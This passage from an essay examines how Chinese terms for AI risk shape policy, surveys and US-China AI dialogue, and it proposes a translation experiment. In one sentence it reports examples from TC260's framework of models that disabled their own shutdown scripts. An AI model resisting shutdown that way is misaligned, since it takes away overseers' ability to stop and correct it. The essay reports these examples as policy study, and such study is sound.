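Huang Tiejun and Zhou Bowen have both led state-backed laboratories, speak publicly about the dangers of advanced AI, and have the same Chinese vocabulary for doing so. Huang called for spending as much on dealing with risks as on development, and he signed the pause letter. Later he compared AI to a spear and said that people should build stronger shields instead of blunting it. Zhou argues that safety and ability should advance at the same rate, like a line rising at 45 degrees. Logogram finds that BAAI, which Huang has led, has produced little safety research, while Zhou's laboratory in Shanghai has one of the largest and best safety groups in China. The laboratories' priorities and budgets can account for this difference, but wording can't.

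China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes is a network of existing organisations that mainly represents the country abroad. Unlike the original British and American institutes, it doesn't test new models itself. Singer and colleagues attribute its creation to a small group of well-connected experts who had worried about catastrophic risks for years and saw an opportunity after Britain's 2023 summit on AI safety. They think the government supported it mainly because it wanted a voice in international discussions. The experts needed contacts, meetings and official backing, and a different word for existential risk probably wouldn't have helped them get these sooner.

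Chinese respondents are also unusually optimistic about AI. In a 2022 Ipsos survey that Corvino and Li cite, 78 per cent of them thought its benefits outweighed its drawbacks, compared with 35 per cent of Americans. Xue Lan explains this historically in a July 2026 interview with People's Daily, translated by Pekingnology (2026). He says Europeans and Americans remember how painful the early industrial revolutions were, while the new technologies were already mature when they reached China. He agrees with his interviewer that Chinese people also fear falling behind.

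Xue's history is an interesting guess without data to support it, and people can be optimistic about AI and still fear it. In Zeng and Sun's survey, 77 per cent thought people should develop strong AI and 68 per cent thought it posed an existential risk, so many must have believed both. Xue himself calls losing control the most concerning kind of AI risk and says people must prevent AI from improving itself without human involvement. Optimism may explain why few Chinese respondents want to stop AI development, but it explains less well whether someone understands the danger.

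### Who gets to define the risk

Dong Ting of Tsinghua, who takes part in the American-Chinese glossary project, gives vocabulary a bigger role than the other explanations do. In *What is artificial intelligence's greatest risk?*, Dong (2025) asks why governments keep competing if they agree that AI threatens human survival, and answers that defining the risk has become part of the competition. She says the United States talks about "existential risks" from "frontier models", which makes American companies look like both the source of the danger and essential to controlling it. Europe talks about ethics and trustworthy AI, where it has experience as a regulator, and China calls AI safety a global public good that a few countries shouldn't monopolise.

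If Dong is right, a Chinese official may resist "existential risk" because it is an American term, and would recognise it as one in any translation, so choosing 存在 instead of 生存 wouldn't help. A home-grown word such as 失控 might, because it isn't associated with Silicon Valley. Her argument therefore supports the idea that vocabulary matters, but gives little reason to think the translators' choice between synonyms made a difference.

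Dong overstates when she writes that people now construct stories about risk first and deduce the technical threats afterwards. Some examples in TC260's latest framework, such as models that disabled their own shutdown scripts, don't depend on a narrative. She accepts that technical research and safeguards are necessary however people define the danger. Her account also fits governments better than Chinese scientists, several of whom have signed statements that use the supposedly American terms. One of these, from the International Dialogues on AI Safety in 2024, mentions "catastrophic or even existential risks to humanity within our lifetimes".

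In May 2026, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to set up an official dialogue on AI, the first since a single meeting in May 2024. According to Concordia AI's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* (2026), the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, wanted to stop powerful models from reaching non-state groups. The article also summarises the views of Chinese experts. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua, Cai Cuihong of Fudan University and a leading foreign-policy think tank all named loss of control among the shared dangers, but none of the summaries mentions existential risk.

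Some of the experts treat terminology as a practical problem. Xiao Qian, also of Tsinghua, proposed a "dialogue on terminology and risk frameworks", alongside exchanges on testing and a way for the two governments to communicate about incidents. Cai wrote that China wouldn't accept being drawn into risk-assessment frameworks that the United States alone had defined, which is close to Dong's concern. Pekingnology reported that the first dedicated talks were due in mid-September, and in October Concordia AI was discussing what would follow another meeting between the two presidents.

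The dialogue stopped for two years and restarted because the leaders decided to talk again. The Chinese words for AI risk did not change in that time. The broad meaning of 失控 ("loss of control") will matter more once the negotiators have to agree on which incidents to report.

### An experiment on the words themselves

Researchers could test the effect of a translation at modest cost. They would write a short Chinese passage about advanced AI and randomly assign readers to versions that use 生存风险, 存在风险 or 灭绝风险 but are otherwise identical. All readers would then answer the same questions about how likely the danger is, how much it worries them, and whether they would support a particular safety rule. They would also say which outcomes the term covers, such as mass unemployment, extinction or a permanent world dictatorship.

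The terms differ in meaning as well as tone, which complicates the results. If 灭绝风险 produced lower estimates than 生存风险, readers might have found it less believable, or they might have been judging a narrower event. To separate these effects, a study should also give half the readers of each version the same full definition. If the gap disappears among those readers, that would show that the terms had led people to imagine different outcomes. If it remains, the connotation of the word is probably responsible.

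The number of people needed depends on how large an effect the researchers want to detect. For two versions that produce agreement rates p₁ and p₂, the standard approximation for the size n of each group is:

n ≈ 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise from 50 to 60 per cent at the usual 5 per cent significance level, a study needs about 385 people in each group. For a rise from 50 to 55 per cent, it needs about 1,560 in each. Corvino and Li had 1,028 students, so they could have used a different word with each half and detected a ten-point effect without recruiting anyone else.

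A Japanese version could compare 存亡リスク, 絶滅リスク and 実存的リスク (jitsuzonteki risuku, which uses the word for "existential" from existentialist philosophy). For "alignment", it could compare アライメント (araimento), which most readers won't know, with an ordinary word for agreement such as 一致 (itchi). Asking the same people again a month later would show whether they remembered the argument and still used the word they had first read.
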